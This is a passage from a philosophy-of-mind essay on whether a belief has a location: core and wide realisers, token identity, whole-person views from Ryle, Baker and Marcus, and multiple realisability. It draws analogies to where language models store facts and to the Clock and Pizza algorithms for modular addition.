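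The distinction also applies to language models. Suppose two copies of a model differ only in v, one column of the second weight matrix in the last feed-forward block. One copy completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the other with "Rome", but they complete nearly all other prompts the same way. Then v is the core realiser of the stored fact, because v varies with the fact while the rest of the network stays the same.

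By itself, though, v is only a list of numbers. When the prompt is about the tower, the first table produces a number a, which measures how well the prompt fits the pattern that goes with v. The block then adds a times v to the running total, h. To score a word piece, the model takes that word piece's own list of numbers, multiplies it with the running total entry by entry, and adds up the results. If u is the list for "Paris", then, leaving aside some details, the score for "Paris" is:

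u · (h + av) = u · h + a(u · v)

So v changes the score for "Paris" by a(u · v). The size of a depends on earlier layers, which have combined "Eiffel" with "Tower", and u comes from another table. If an engineer swapped the lists for "Paris" and "Rome", v would raise the score for "Rome" by as much as it used to raise the score for "Paris". The numbers in v would not have changed, but they would no longer help to store the fact that the tower is in Paris.

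The total realiser must therefore include v, the earlier layers, the attention blocks and the table of output lists, which together make up more or less the whole network. If we treat the network as the system, a working chip and electricity are background conditions, like the oxygen in the air. But if we think only a running machine can store a fact, the chip is also part of the total realiser.

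"Where is the fact?" can mean what makes this model different from one that puts the tower in Rome, or what is enough for the model to have the fact. The answer to the first question is v, which may be a tiny fraction of the weights, and the answer to the second is the whole network. Likewise, two scientists may both be right if one says that the woman's knowledge of the tower is in a small group of connections and the other says that it takes most of her brain. Both answers give the location of a realiser. On the role functionalist's view, the belief itself is the woman's having some state that plays the role, and its location is no narrower than hers.

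Which part counts as the core also depends on which models we compare. The model that outputs "Rome" differs from the original only in v, but a model never trained on the name "Eiffel" would differ in many more weights. Robert Wilson makes a similar point about people. He defines a core realiser as the part of the system that we can most readily identify as playing a crucial causal role, and which part that is depends on what we already know and what we are asking. He doesn't think total realisers depend on our interests in this way, because we discover rather than decide what belongs to a system such as the digestive system.

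One could try to restore a single answer by requiring more of a realiser. Robert Wilson (2004), in *Realization*, discusses a proposal by Lyons on which a physical base realises a system for some mental task only if it performs the task without relying on other mental functions, performs no other mental function, and has no smaller part that would do. Such a base would have one clear location. But v doesn't qualify because it relies on the rest of the network, and the whole network doesn't qualify because it does many other things. Wilson points out that the proposal fits badly with networks that spread their functions over many units. It would also be hard to apply to the body, since the circulatory system both distributes nutrients and removes waste. Under this stricter definition, most beliefs and stored facts may have no realiser at all.

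### Realisers that reach outside the believer

The total realiser of a belief may extend beyond the believer. Robert Wilson argues that philosophers have usually assumed both that a realiser is sufficient for the state it realises and that it consists entirely of physical states within the individual who has that state. He thinks that for many properties nothing meets both conditions.

Wilson's clearest example comes from biology. An organism's fitness is its tendency to survive and reproduce, which biologists can express as a probability of surviving, say 0.7, and an expected number of offspring, say 2.2. Two physically identical animals can differ in fitness because one lives among predators and the other doesn't. So only a state of a larger system, the animal together with its environment, is enough to give the animal a certain fitness. Wilson calls such a state a wide realiser, because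 part of it is outside the individual that has the property.

He argues that beliefs have wide realisers too. Suppose the woman has an exact physical double on a distant planet, who grew up with photographs of a different tower in a different city. The double's neural state is exactly like the woman's but has no connection to the Eiffel Tower, so it may not be a belief about that tower. If it isn't, the woman's neural state isn't sufficient for her belief. A sufficient base would also include her links to the tower through teachers, books and photographs, and perhaps the tower itself. Similarly, what makes a language model's numbers about the tower may include the people who saw it and wrote the model's training text.

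A defender of internal realisers could answer that the tower and the teachers are only background conditions, like oxygen. The realiser would then still be inside the woman's head, and it would be sufficient given the right surroundings. Wilson thinks this makes realisation far too easy. If anything can count as background, a single neuron could realise a pain, an anxiety or the belief that trees are green, with the rest of the brain as background. We therefore need a principled line between realiser and background. But Wilson's own line depends on what counts as a system, and he conceded in 2004 that he had not explained this notion. An animal and its predators do not obviously form a system in the way that the parts of the digestive tract do.

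Even if beliefs have wide realisers, it doesn't follow that the woman's belief is partly in Paris. A wife can become a widow because of an accident on another continent. What makes her a widow is then partly on that continent, but she is a widow wherever she is. Wilson similarly says that his own belief that Paris is the capital of France remains his, although its realiser extends beyond him.

In such a case the core realiser can still be inside the head, with only the rest of the total realiser outside. Wilson thinks that for some actions the core is partly outside too. When someone withdraws money by signing a slip at a bank, the core realiser is the signing, which involves a hand, a pen and paper. He doesn't claim this about ordinary beliefs, so his argument is more modest than the extended-mind thesis, on which a notebook can be part of someone's memory.

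### When the realiser may also be the belief

Wilson's argument counts against the claim that each token belief is identical to a state of the brain. If what suffices for the woman's belief includes things outside her, it is not a brain state. He says the belief could at most be identical to its core realiser, which he thinks would do little to support the identity view. Melnyk's account of realisation makes that option look better than Wilson allows.

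Melnyk treats realisation as a relation between tokens. His example is a headache. Suppose that to have a headache is to be in some state or other that meets a condition C, such as representing (without using concepts) that something is wrong in one's head. A particular event in a man's brain realises his present headache if:

1. having a headache just is having some state or other that meets C;
2. the brain event is of a type that in fact meets C;
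3. the headache that must therefore exist is the very headache he has.

These conditions leave open whether the headache and the brain event are one thing or two. In Melnyk's words, identity between them is "neither required nor forbidden". He therefore departs from the usual rule that nothing realises itself, and White objects that such a loose account makes realisation too easy to achieve. But if Melnyk is right, someone can hold both that believing something is not a type of neural state, since other kinds of state could play the role, and that this woman's token belief is a token neural state. On that position, the realisation view is true of types and the identity view is true of tokens, so by Leibniz's law her belief is where the neural state is.

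This neural state could be N, the core realiser, even if N is sufficient only in combination with the rest of the world. Melnyk requires a realiser to be of a type that "in fact" meets the condition, and he allows it to meet the condition because of how other physical things are arranged. N might meet the condition for being a belief about the Eiffel Tower partly because of the tower, without the tower being part of the belief, as in Davidson's comparison with sunburn.

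Whether N is the belief depends on how we count tokens. When a man pays his plumber by signing a cheque, we can count one act, which is both a signing and a payment, or two acts, one done by means of the other. If there is one act, he paid at the kitchen table where he signed. If there are two, where he signed doesn't settle where he paid. Similarly, if the woman's being in N and her believing that the tower is in Paris are one state, the belief is in a particular part of her brain. If they are two states, N is in that part of her brain, but the belief has no location more exact than the woman herself.

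## The whole-system view: a belief has no place inside the believer

People who hold the identity or realisation view start with a neural state N and ask how the woman's belief is related to it. Some philosophers think this starting point is a mistake. They think her belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is a state of the whole person, and is no more inside her than her fitness is. They accept that she couldn't believe anything without a brain, but deny that the belief is in any part of it.

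### Being prone to act, think and feel

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these things are organised, but the visitor takes it for another thing of the same kind. Ryle called this a category mistake, and he thought people make the same kind of mistake when they treat the mind as a hidden mechanism behind behaviour. Owens points out in *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (2014) that this objection applies as much to a mechanism made of brain tissue as to a ghostly one.

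According to Ryle, a skater who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin tells others so without hesitation, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. She is also prone to skate warily, to shudder and to imagine accidents. On his account, her belief consists in being prone to do all this.

Critics often call Ryle a behaviourist, someone who defines mental states by outward behaviour alone. Owens argues that this is wrong, because the dispositions Ryle lists include imagining things and having feelings. Behaviourists also face a problem of circularity. What a believer does depends on what she wants, so beliefs can't be defined by behaviour without mentioning desires, and desires can't be defined without mentioning beliefs. Functionalists escape this circle by defining mental states together. Owens avoids it by not trying to define beliefs one at a time, and he accepts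 that no fixed set of dispositions is necessary or sufficient for a given belief.

Eric Schwitzgebel has developed Ryle's approach. On his account, to believe something is to fit a "dispositional stereotype", the pattern of acting, reasoning and feeling that people associate with that belief. His *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* describes a parent who sincerely says that his children's happiness matters far more than their success at school. To find out whether he believes it, we should also ask whether signs that they are happy please him more than good grades do. If they don't, his sincerity isn't enough to show that he believes it, and presumably a scan that found the sentence stored in his brain wouldn't be enough either.

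Owens thinks matching beliefs to stereotypes one by one is still too piecemeal. Believing the ice is thin makes a skater cautious only if she minds falling in, so he thinks our descriptions of her beliefs, desires and character together describe one overall profile. If he is right, there is less reason to expect each belief to have its own place inside her.

None of this shows that beliefs are not in the head. Armstrong could accept this account of the skater and still say that her disposition is the brain state that makes her skate warily, just as he identified the brittleness of glass with the way its molecules bond. Owens replies that when we ascribe a disposition, we are not picking out an inner state with a certain causal role. To decide between them, we need some other reason to think that a belief belongs to the whole person.

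### A state like health

In *Explaining Attitudes* (1995), Lynne Rudder Baker gave the name "Standard View" to the claim that beliefs, if there are any, are particular brain states, or are constituted by or realised in such states. She rejected all three versions, and thought that putting beliefs in an immaterial soul was no better. In the chapter *Belief without reification* (1995), she argued that a belief is a state of the whole person, not of the brain or any other part. In her view, what someone believes depends on what she would do, say and think in various circumstances. Baker called her position Practical Realism because she thought that beliefs are real even though they are not things inside us.

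She compared beliefs to states of health. The comparison works well for type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys cells in the pancreas and the patient can no longer control her blood sugar. The damage is in her pancreas, but she is the one who is diabetic. A broken leg is also a matter of health, though, and the fracture is in the leg. So the comparison shows that a person can have a condition with no place of its own inside her, but it doesn't show whether a belief is more like diabetes or a fracture.

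In a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Daniel Dennett gave an example that supports the whole-system view. Fodor held that believing something requires a sentence-like representation of it in the brain. Dennett had heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early".

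Suppose a chess program prefers positions in which its pieces can reach many squares. A queen in the open can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring its queen out. Someone who searched the code for a rule about bringing out the queen would find only a rule about counting the squares that pieces can reach.

The example shows that a description of what a system thinks can be accurate and useful for prediction without matching any separate item inside the system. (Whether the program literally thinks anything is a separate question, which also arises when philosophers interpret language models in this way.) The example doesn't rule out such items, since another programmer could have written an explicit instruction to bring the queen out by the sixth move, and the designer's remark would have been just as useful.

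Dennett's example also differs from the woman's knowledge. A preference for early queen moves can result from more general preferences, but no general habit of mind would lead her to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris rather than Lyon. She had to learn it, and learning it must have changed something in her. So the example is a better guide to general outlooks, such as a man's belief that strangers are dangerous, than to single facts that people learn from a book.

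### The argument that there are no token states

A more radical argument concerns what sort of thing a state is. Token identity theorists assume that besides the woman, and besides the property of believing that the tower is in Paris, there is also her particular state of believing it. Steward (2000), in *The Ontology of Mind*, called it a serious mistake to treat states as particular things in the way that events are. Marcus, in *Why There Are No Token States*, supports her with a more direct argument. By a particular he means an individual thing or event, such as a kidney or a walk across a street, as opposed to a property that many things can have. His argument runs roughly as follows:

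1. Every kind of particular comes with rules for counting its members and for telling whether this one is the same as that one.
2. States such as believing have no such rules.
3. So there are no particular states of believing.
4. Token identity requires a particular state of believing that is the same thing as a particular neural state.
5. So token identity is false of beliefs.

Most of Marcus's paper defends the second step. He begins by comparing states with events. Crossing an avenue is an event. If a man does it twice, there are two crossings, and if something stops him halfway, he was crossing the avenue but never crossed it. Believing that the tower is in Paris is a state, and it can't be left unfinished in this way. If the woman has believed it for thirty years, she believed it during every week of those years, whereas half a crossing isn't a crossing. So we ask how long she has believed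 it, not how many times. When people ask how many times someone has thought something, Marcus says they are counting the occasions when it came to mind, which are events.

Marcus thinks that beliefs and objects persist in different ways. We can ask whether a woman still has the kidneys she was born with, because we know what it would be for a surgeon to replace one. But Marcus argues that our understanding of belief gives us no way to distinguish her still having last year's belief that the tower is in Paris from her having an exact replacement. On this view, for her to still have the belief is just for her to still believe that the tower is in Paris.

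He adds two observations about how we speak. We can ask how long a table has been red or how long it has not been red, but we can count only the cupcakes that are in a box, not the absent ones. States are like redness in this respect, unlike objects and events. We also say that there was much hatred between two people, as we say that there was much water in the pot, but not that there were three hatreds.

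Marcus concludes that "her belief" refers to a property of the woman that other people can also have. If five people at a dinner believe that the tower is in Paris, they are all in the same state, and counting their beliefs just means counting the people.

A defender of token states might say that they are tropes. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as this car's whiteness as distinct from the whiteness of the car beside it. Marcus replies that tropes have the same problem, since nothing could settle whether the car has one whiteness all day, a new one every moment, or two that alternate. He also thinks tropes wouldn't help the token identity theorist. An instance of whiteness can't be an instance of blueness, because white and blue are different colours. By the same reasoning, the woman's believing could be her being in N only if believing and being in N were the same property,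 which is type identity, the view that token identity was meant to replace.

The other proposal is that token states are facts. Marcus objects that a different property makes a different fact, so the fact that the woman believes something about the tower can't be the fact that she is in N. This objection is less convincing. Someone who agrees with Yablo that believing is related to N as red is to scarlet could reply that a light's being scarlet just is its being red on this occasion, although red and scarlet are different properties. Marcus considers a reply of this kind and calls it "a desperate measure", but leaves a full answer for another time.

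One might also object that Marcus draws conclusions about the world from the way we talk. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* suggests that we may speak of beliefs as separate things because communication requires us to put a general sense of someone's mind into separate sentences. If so, ordinary speech may be a poor guide to what beliefs are. Marcus answers that it would make no difference to any explanation whether a person's belief had persisted or a copy had replaced it, and that no science studies the question.

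That answer works for believing, but not for everything we might call a belief. Suppose the woman has two separate groups of connections, either of which would be enough to make her answer "Paris". We would say that she believes the tower is in Paris, not that she has two such beliefs, which supports Marcus's account of believing. But a neuroscientist could count the groups and say what would count as replacing one of them. So even if Marcus is right, the woman may have stored items with definite places, although her believing isn't one of them. On the storage picture, "her belief" can mean such an item.

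### Causes without a place

If the woman's belief helps to make her say "Paris", then, as Lewis argued, it must be something physical. It must also, it seems, be somewhere in her body, because otherwise it is hard to see how it could have any effect.

Ryle denied that beliefs are causes, but few philosophers have followed him. Marcus accepts that beliefs have a part in causing things, and compares them to a fair complexion, which leads to many sunburns. A man with fair skin burns easily because he has a certain property, and we needn't suppose that his complexion is a further thing that acts on him. In the same way, the woman says "Paris" because she believes that the tower is there. Her nerves and muscles move her mouth, and her belief explains why she says "Paris" rather than "Lyon".

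Baker also argued that a belief can explain something without being a brain state. She proposed a general test for whether one thing causally explains another, and argued that explanations in terms of belief easily pass it. Everyday cases show the appeal of this view. If the woman had thought the tower was in Lyon, she would have bought a ticket to Lyon, and we can know this without knowing anything about her neurons.

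Von Eckardt and Poland (2000), in *In Defense of the Standard View*, reply that the argument from causes to brain states doesn't need the strict idea of causal explanation that Baker attacked. They rebuild it with physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, as an extra premise, and argue that Baker's objections to materialism don't apply to physicalism as they understand it. But physicalism alone doesn't place the belief in the woman's brain. A physicalist can say that a physical condition of the whole woman explains her answer. To get from the belief to a particular brain state, the argument also has to show that some smaller part of her explains everything we say the belief explains.

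Marcus's own example supports this possibility. The man has a fair complexion because his skin is fair, so his complexion is a property located on the surface of his body. Marcus has shown that a cause needn't be a particular, but a property can still belong to a part of a person, and the woman's belief could likewise be a property of her brain.

Some philosophers think that our concept of belief rules out locating a belief inside the believer. M. R. Bennett and P. M. S. Hacker use the term "mereological fallacy" for applying words to parts of an animal when those words make sense only for the whole animal. Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, answers that we often extend words without error. For example, we say that people fly to Turin, though they can't fly as birds do. The neuroscientist Chris Frith writes that the brain tells bumps from hollows by using the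 rule that light comes from above. Crane takes Frith to be using the rule to model how the brain passes from one state to another, which doesn't require the rule to be written anywhere in the brain.

Crane seems right that it makes sense to say that brains represent things. But this doesn't give the woman's belief a place either, because on his account, as in the chess example, a description can be good even if nothing inside corresponds to it separately. So asking which way of speaking is proper can't settle whether her belief is a property of her brain or of the whole of her.

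### Depending on a part without being in it

Suppose a small stroke destroys N, and the woman no longer knows where the Eiffel Tower is but still knows everything else she did before. We would naturally conclude that the knowledge was in the tissue she lost.

The usual reply is that a state can depend on a part without being in that part. The stroke took away one piece of knowledge, much as a piano loses one note if the strings for middle C snap. But sounding middle C also takes a key, a hammer and a soundboard, and it is something the whole piano does. So a very specific loss can still be the loss of something that belonged to the whole.

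This reply answers the argument from damage, but it doesn't show that the knowledge wasn't in the tissue. If the woman's belief had been identical to N, destroying N would also have removed it.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to remove the part and see whether the thing in question goes with it. If someone takes the punctured front wheel off a bicycle, the puncture goes too, but a diabetic woman still has diabetes after a surgeon removes her pancreas. A language model's stored fact looks more like the diabetes, since the column of weights v helps to store it only in a network with the right output lists.

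The test isn't decisive, however, because a thing can have a location and still depend on its surroundings for what it is, as a dollar bill in a wallet does. An identity theorist can say that N is the woman's belief as long as the rest of her brain is around it, and that v is the stored fact as long as it is in the right network.

So the difference between depending on a part and being in it protects the whole-system view from the evidence from brain damage, but doesn't support the view. Support has to come from reasons to think that a belief is a condition of the believer, like being solvent, and not an item, like a banknote. Marcus and Baker offer such reasons. They are strong reasons when applied to a person's believing something, but they don't rule out a stored item that has a place and that her believing depends on.

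### Realisation by the whole system

Baker denied that beliefs are realised in particular brain states. Whether this conflicts with a version of the realisation view depends on what that version takes the realiser to be. The total realiser of a stored fact is more or less the whole network, and role functionalists already say that the woman's belief has no narrower location than the woman herself. Someone who thinks a belief is a state of the whole person can agree that her whole physical condition, perhaps together with her surroundings, makes it true that she has the belief.

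Marcus's argument also leaves room for this. If there are no token states, no token neural state realises a token belief, but he allows that one type of state might realise another. Baker made a stronger claim than his argument requires. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baker, Lynne Rudder (1944–)*, she held that beliefs don't even supervene on brain states, which means that two people with identical brains could have different beliefs. Beliefs could still supervene on a wider physical base, such as the woman's brain together with her history and the tower.

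Baker's critics challenged several of these points in *Explaining Beliefs* (Meijers 2001), which collects essays by Fred Dretske, Louise Antony and others. Her reply, *Practical realism defended* (2001), covers causal explanation and her main argument against the Standard View. A defender of that view could respond that Baker attacks a stronger claim than the view needs. If "particular brain states" means a separate neural state for each belief, the defender can give that up and say that one large brain state realises many beliefs at once. A belief would then have no place of its own within the brain, which is much of what Baker wanted, but it would still depend on the brain in a way that she denied.

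Role functionalism still differs from the whole-system view in requiring some inner state to play the belief's whole role. Owens shows how this could matter with patients whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. If such a patient sees a picture only in the left half of his visual field, the information goes to the right half of his brain. He can draw the object with his left hand, but he says he saw nothing, because the left half of his brain controls his speech. Owens argues that no state of this patient plays the full role of a belief about the picture, since that role includes both speaking and drawing.

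A functionalist who accepts this has to say that the patient has no such belief, or else loosen the role that defines belief. A dispositionalist can say that he is prone to draw the object and to deny having seen it, and that there needn't be a further fact about whether he really believes it was there. That describes him fairly but doesn't explain why his hand and his speech disagree. They disagree because the information reached only one side of his brain, so even someone who thinks the belief has no location in him has to say where the information went.

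## Can the same state be in a different place, or be made differently?

The woman's brother also believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. His belief might depend on a different part of the brain from hers, or on neurons that work differently. Only the second possibility would count against type identity, the claim that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state.

### One kind of state, many realisers

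In a paper of 1967, Hilary Putnam argued against type identity from the variety of animals that seem to feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses as examples. If pain is one kind of brain state, all these animals must share that kind of state, and each must be in it exactly when it is in pain. Their nervous systems differ so much that Putnam thought this very unlikely, and a robot or a Martian in pain would make it harder still to believe. His argument is short:

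1. Physical states of different kinds can realise any given kind of mental state.
2. If they can, that kind of mental state is not identical to any one physical kind.
3. So no kind of mental state is identical to a physical kind.

The second premise is hard to deny. If pain were identical to the firing of C-fibres and also to a different process in octopuses, the two processes would have to be identical to each other. Putnam needed only part of the first premise. The identity theorists of the time made a claim about every kind of mental state, so one exception would have refuted them.

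Jerry Fodor extended the argument to scientific laws in 1974. Suppose it is a law of psychology that people who believe the tower is in Paris, and want to see it, tend to go to Paris. Deriving this law from neuroscience would require replacing "believe the tower is in Paris" with a neural term. If the belief has many realisers, the replacement will be a long list, "N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or ...". Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would appear in any law of neuroscience.

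The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described a case in which a psychological law is more useful than a physical one. A pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that the American emergency number is 911 can predict that he will dial another 1. He could have learned the number, noticed the crash and moved his finger in countless physically different ways. An account of the nerves and muscles involved in one of those ways would miss what they all have in common.

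Fodor still accepted that each particular mental event is a physical event, so neither argument shows that the woman's own belief has no location. Terence Horgan wrote in 1993 that the variety might extend beyond differences between species or people. For all anyone knew, even one person's brain at a single moment might have several ways of realising the same belief.

### Narrower kinds and coarser kinds

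One reply is to make the identities narrower, as Lewis did when he tied them to populations. Jaegwon Kim proposed a separate identity for each type of physical structure, so that pain might be one kind of state in humans and another in octopuses. Temperature is a precedent from physics. In a gas, it is the average energy of the molecules' motion. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate, it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Philosophers still treat temperature as a standard example of successful reduction.

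This reply works well as long as the realisers vary only between species. If they vary between the woman and her brother, each identity has to be restricted to one individual or, if Horgan's suggestion is right, to one individual at a particular moment. A type of neural state with only one member is hardly a type, so the position is then close to token identity.

Other philosophers reply that the supposed examples of multiple realisation do not involve different kinds of physical state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale point out that people who cite these examples describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. They say that an octopus and a woman are both "in pain", ignoring how their pains differ, but count any small difference between their neurons as a difference in kind. Bechtel and Mundale expect mental and neural kinds to match across species if both are described at the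 same level of detail. They also note that neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human vision by studying macaques, which would be surprising if the two species saw by quite different means.

Lawrence Shapiro argues that a physical difference between two devices makes them different realisations of a kind only if it changes how they do the job that defines the kind. Steel and aluminium corkscrews pull corks in the same way, so they don't count as different realisations. But if two devices do the job by really different means, he argues, they will have few interesting laws in common, and there is little reason to class them as one kind. All mousetraps catch mice, but little else is true of mousetraps in general, and Shapiro calls such generalisations "numbingly dull". So in any supposed example of multiple realisation, either the realisers are alike in the ways that matter or there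 is little reason to treat them as one kind.

Mark Couch makes a similar point about the eyes of octopuses and primates. The two kinds of eye have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, so they also function differently, responding to different light and at different speeds. Polger applies the same reasoning to sensations, arguing that if an octopus's brain is very unlike ours, we should expect its experiences to be unlike ours too.

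These replies are stronger for pain and sight than for belief. Neither the law about people who want to see the tower nor the prediction about the pedestrian is dull, and both would hold however the believers were made. So Shapiro's dilemma gives us little reason to split up the kind "believes that the tower is in Paris". But a kind that could have different realisers may in fact have only one. Philosophers often cite brains that recover or reorganise after an injury as evidence that there are several, but that evidence mostly concerns a different question.

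### Another place or another make

Kenneth Aizawa uses car engines to separate the question of where something is from the question of how it is built. Some engines have carburettors and others have fuel injection, and some are at the front of the car and others at the back. Vold's *The What And Where Of Mental States* reports that, for Aizawa, unique localisation means roughly always being in the same place, while unique realisation means always being built in the same way. All engines could be at the front but built in many ways, or they could all have one design but some be at the back. Oron Shagrir had already made this point about minds in 1998, saying that different areas of the brain could realise a psychological state without the state being multiply realised.

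In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in two papers from 2000, researchers redirected ferrets' visual pathways to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets came to process some visual stimuli there. Philosophers have cited them as a case of multiple realisation, because tissue that normally serves hearing was now serving vision. But the rewired auditory cortex developed columns of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, which are typical of the visual cortex. Shapiro concludes that the ferrets had the same kind of wiring in a new place.

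Vold gives a similar human example. Most right-handed people process language mainly on the left side of the brain, but after an injury early in life the right side can take over. This shows only that language processing can happen in a different place. To show that it is also made differently, researchers would have to agree on which differences between circuits matter and then compare the circuits on the two sides.

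Type identity allows the same mental state to occur in different places, unless location is part of what defines the neural kind. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, then pain occurs wherever C-fibres fire, even in the feet.

### Otto's notebook

Vold uses the same distinction to argue that a mental state could be partly outside the body. She starts with an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks the address up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the information in it should count as part of his mind. Most readers think this argument depends on functionalism, because it is based on the role that the information plays.

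Vold wants an argument that an identity theorist could accept. She imagines a patient whose neurons are failing. Her doctors grow a clump of replacement neurons in a small device that hooks over her ear, and a long nerve fibre connects it to the rest of her brain. The argument runs:

1. At least some kinds of mental state can be in different places.
2. The skull is not a boundary of any theoretical importance.
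3. Neurons that form part of the basis of a mental state when they are inside the head could do the same in the device.
4. So an object outside the head can be part of the basis of a mental state.

The neurons over the ear are of the same kind as those they replace, so this case doesn't require multiple realisation. An identity theorist can hold that pain is C-fibre firing whichever side of the skull the fibres are on.

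Michael Wheeler objects that this doesn't cover the cases that made the extended mind famous. If Otto is to have the same kind of belief as Inga, neurons must be able to realise that kind of belief in her, and neurons together with the ink and paper of his notebook must be able to realise it in him, which is multiple realisation. Vold grants this, but replies that the new idea in the extended mind was always about where mental states can be, and that most of the controversy comes from the further claim about what they can be made of. In her doctoral thesis, *Location, location, location* (2017), she concludes that the extended mind is a rather conservative idea once it is separated from functionalism.

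Her reply is fair, but it abandons the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Someone who accepts her argument and doubts multiple realisation should say that the patient's mind is partly in the device over her ear, but that no part of Otto's mind is in his notebook.

### Memories that change cells

Neuroscientists have found that the cells involved in a memory can change within days, even in healthy animals. They call this representational drift.

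Ziv and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, studied place cells, which are cells in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Using small microscopes mounted on the heads of mice, they followed thousands of cells over several weeks as the mice repeatedly explored a familiar enclosure. Each day a different set of cells took part in the map of the enclosure, and the sets for any two days overlapped by only about 15 to 25 per cent. But the cells that reappeared fired for the same spot as before, and these were enough to tell where the mouse was.

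Driscoll and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, studied a learned skill in mice, which ran through a virtual maze for a month and performed steadily throughout. In the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, the relation between a cell's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed a great deal over weeks. Some cells stopped carrying information about the maze while others started. As a group, though, the cells carried stable information for more than a week.

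If the woman's belief is like this, a map of the cells behind it could be out of date within a month. Type identity would still hold, because neurons of the same kind in the same area are taking over from one another. Token identity is harder to maintain. Suppose her belief is state N of certain cells on Monday and state M of mostly different cells on Friday. If N and M are two states, one lasting belief cannot be identical to both. An identity theorist could answer that a single neural state passes from cell to cell, as a fire passes from house to house, or that she has a new token of the same belief by Friday. Marcus would say that we can't choose between these answers by appealing to our idea of belief.

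But both experiments recorded activity, and her belief persists while she isn't using it. If a place cell is silent for a few days and then fires at its old location again, some trace of that location must have lasted, presumably in the cell's connections. So the lasting basis of a memory may drift less than the recorded activity does.

### Reordering the units of a network

A trained language model doesn't drift, since its weights normally stay fixed. But two models can hold the same numbers in different places, and here it is possible to say exactly what a pure change of place is. Take a feed-forward block with four hidden units. Write r₁ to r₄ for the rows of its first table of weights and v₁ to v₄ for the columns of its second. The block's output is a sum with one term for each unit:

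FF(h) = v₁f(r₁·h) + v₂f(r₂·h) + v₃f(r₃·h) + v₄f(r₄·h)

An engineer swaps the first and third units by exchanging r₁ with r₃ in one table and v₁ with v₃ in the other. The sum now has the same four terms in a different order, so the output is the same for every possible input. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to order four units. If no two units are alike, that makes 24 different settings of the weights that compute the same function. (The rows and columns have to move together. If the engineer moves only the rows, each test is joined to the wrong contribution.)

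The 24 networks differ only in where their units are. If the third column of one network matters for "Paris", the third column of another may correspond to a unit that has nothing to do with the tower. With 1,024 units, the number of possible orders has more than 2,600 digits. So when two training runs produce weights that look quite different, some of the difference may be just reordering.

Other changes are harder to classify. Many networks use a function f that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, the engineer can double every number in r₁ and halve every number in v₁ without affecting the output. This changes the weights' values but moves nothing. By Shapiro's test, the two versions are still like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, because the unit responds to the same pattern and makes the same contribution in both.

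### Two algorithms or one?

The networks would only really be made differently if they worked out their answers by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) seemed to have found an example in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, but their "clock" had 59 numbers. After training, most networks had arranged the numbers in circles, but they seemed to use the circles in two different ways.

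The Clock method adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, the same direction as 30 degrees, where 1 is.

The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre, 15 degrees clockwise from twelve o'clock. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the midpoint's line. But if the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

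The scores that the two methods give to a possible answer c, when the inputs are a and b, show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The extra factor in Pizza shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can make up for this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, and 91.4 per cent when it had three.

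They also devised a measure, from 0 to 1, of how little the score for the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. The measure was 0.85 for a network with ordinary attention, which they took to be using Clock, and 0.17 for one with fixed attention, which they took to be using Pizza. This evidence suggests that the two networks learned the same ability but used different algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are both versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks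 responds to a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and together the groups single out one answer. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and the researchers found this pattern in networks of several designs. They describe Clock and Pizza as different realisations of the algorithm, so in their view the two methods are made differently but are the same under a coarser description.

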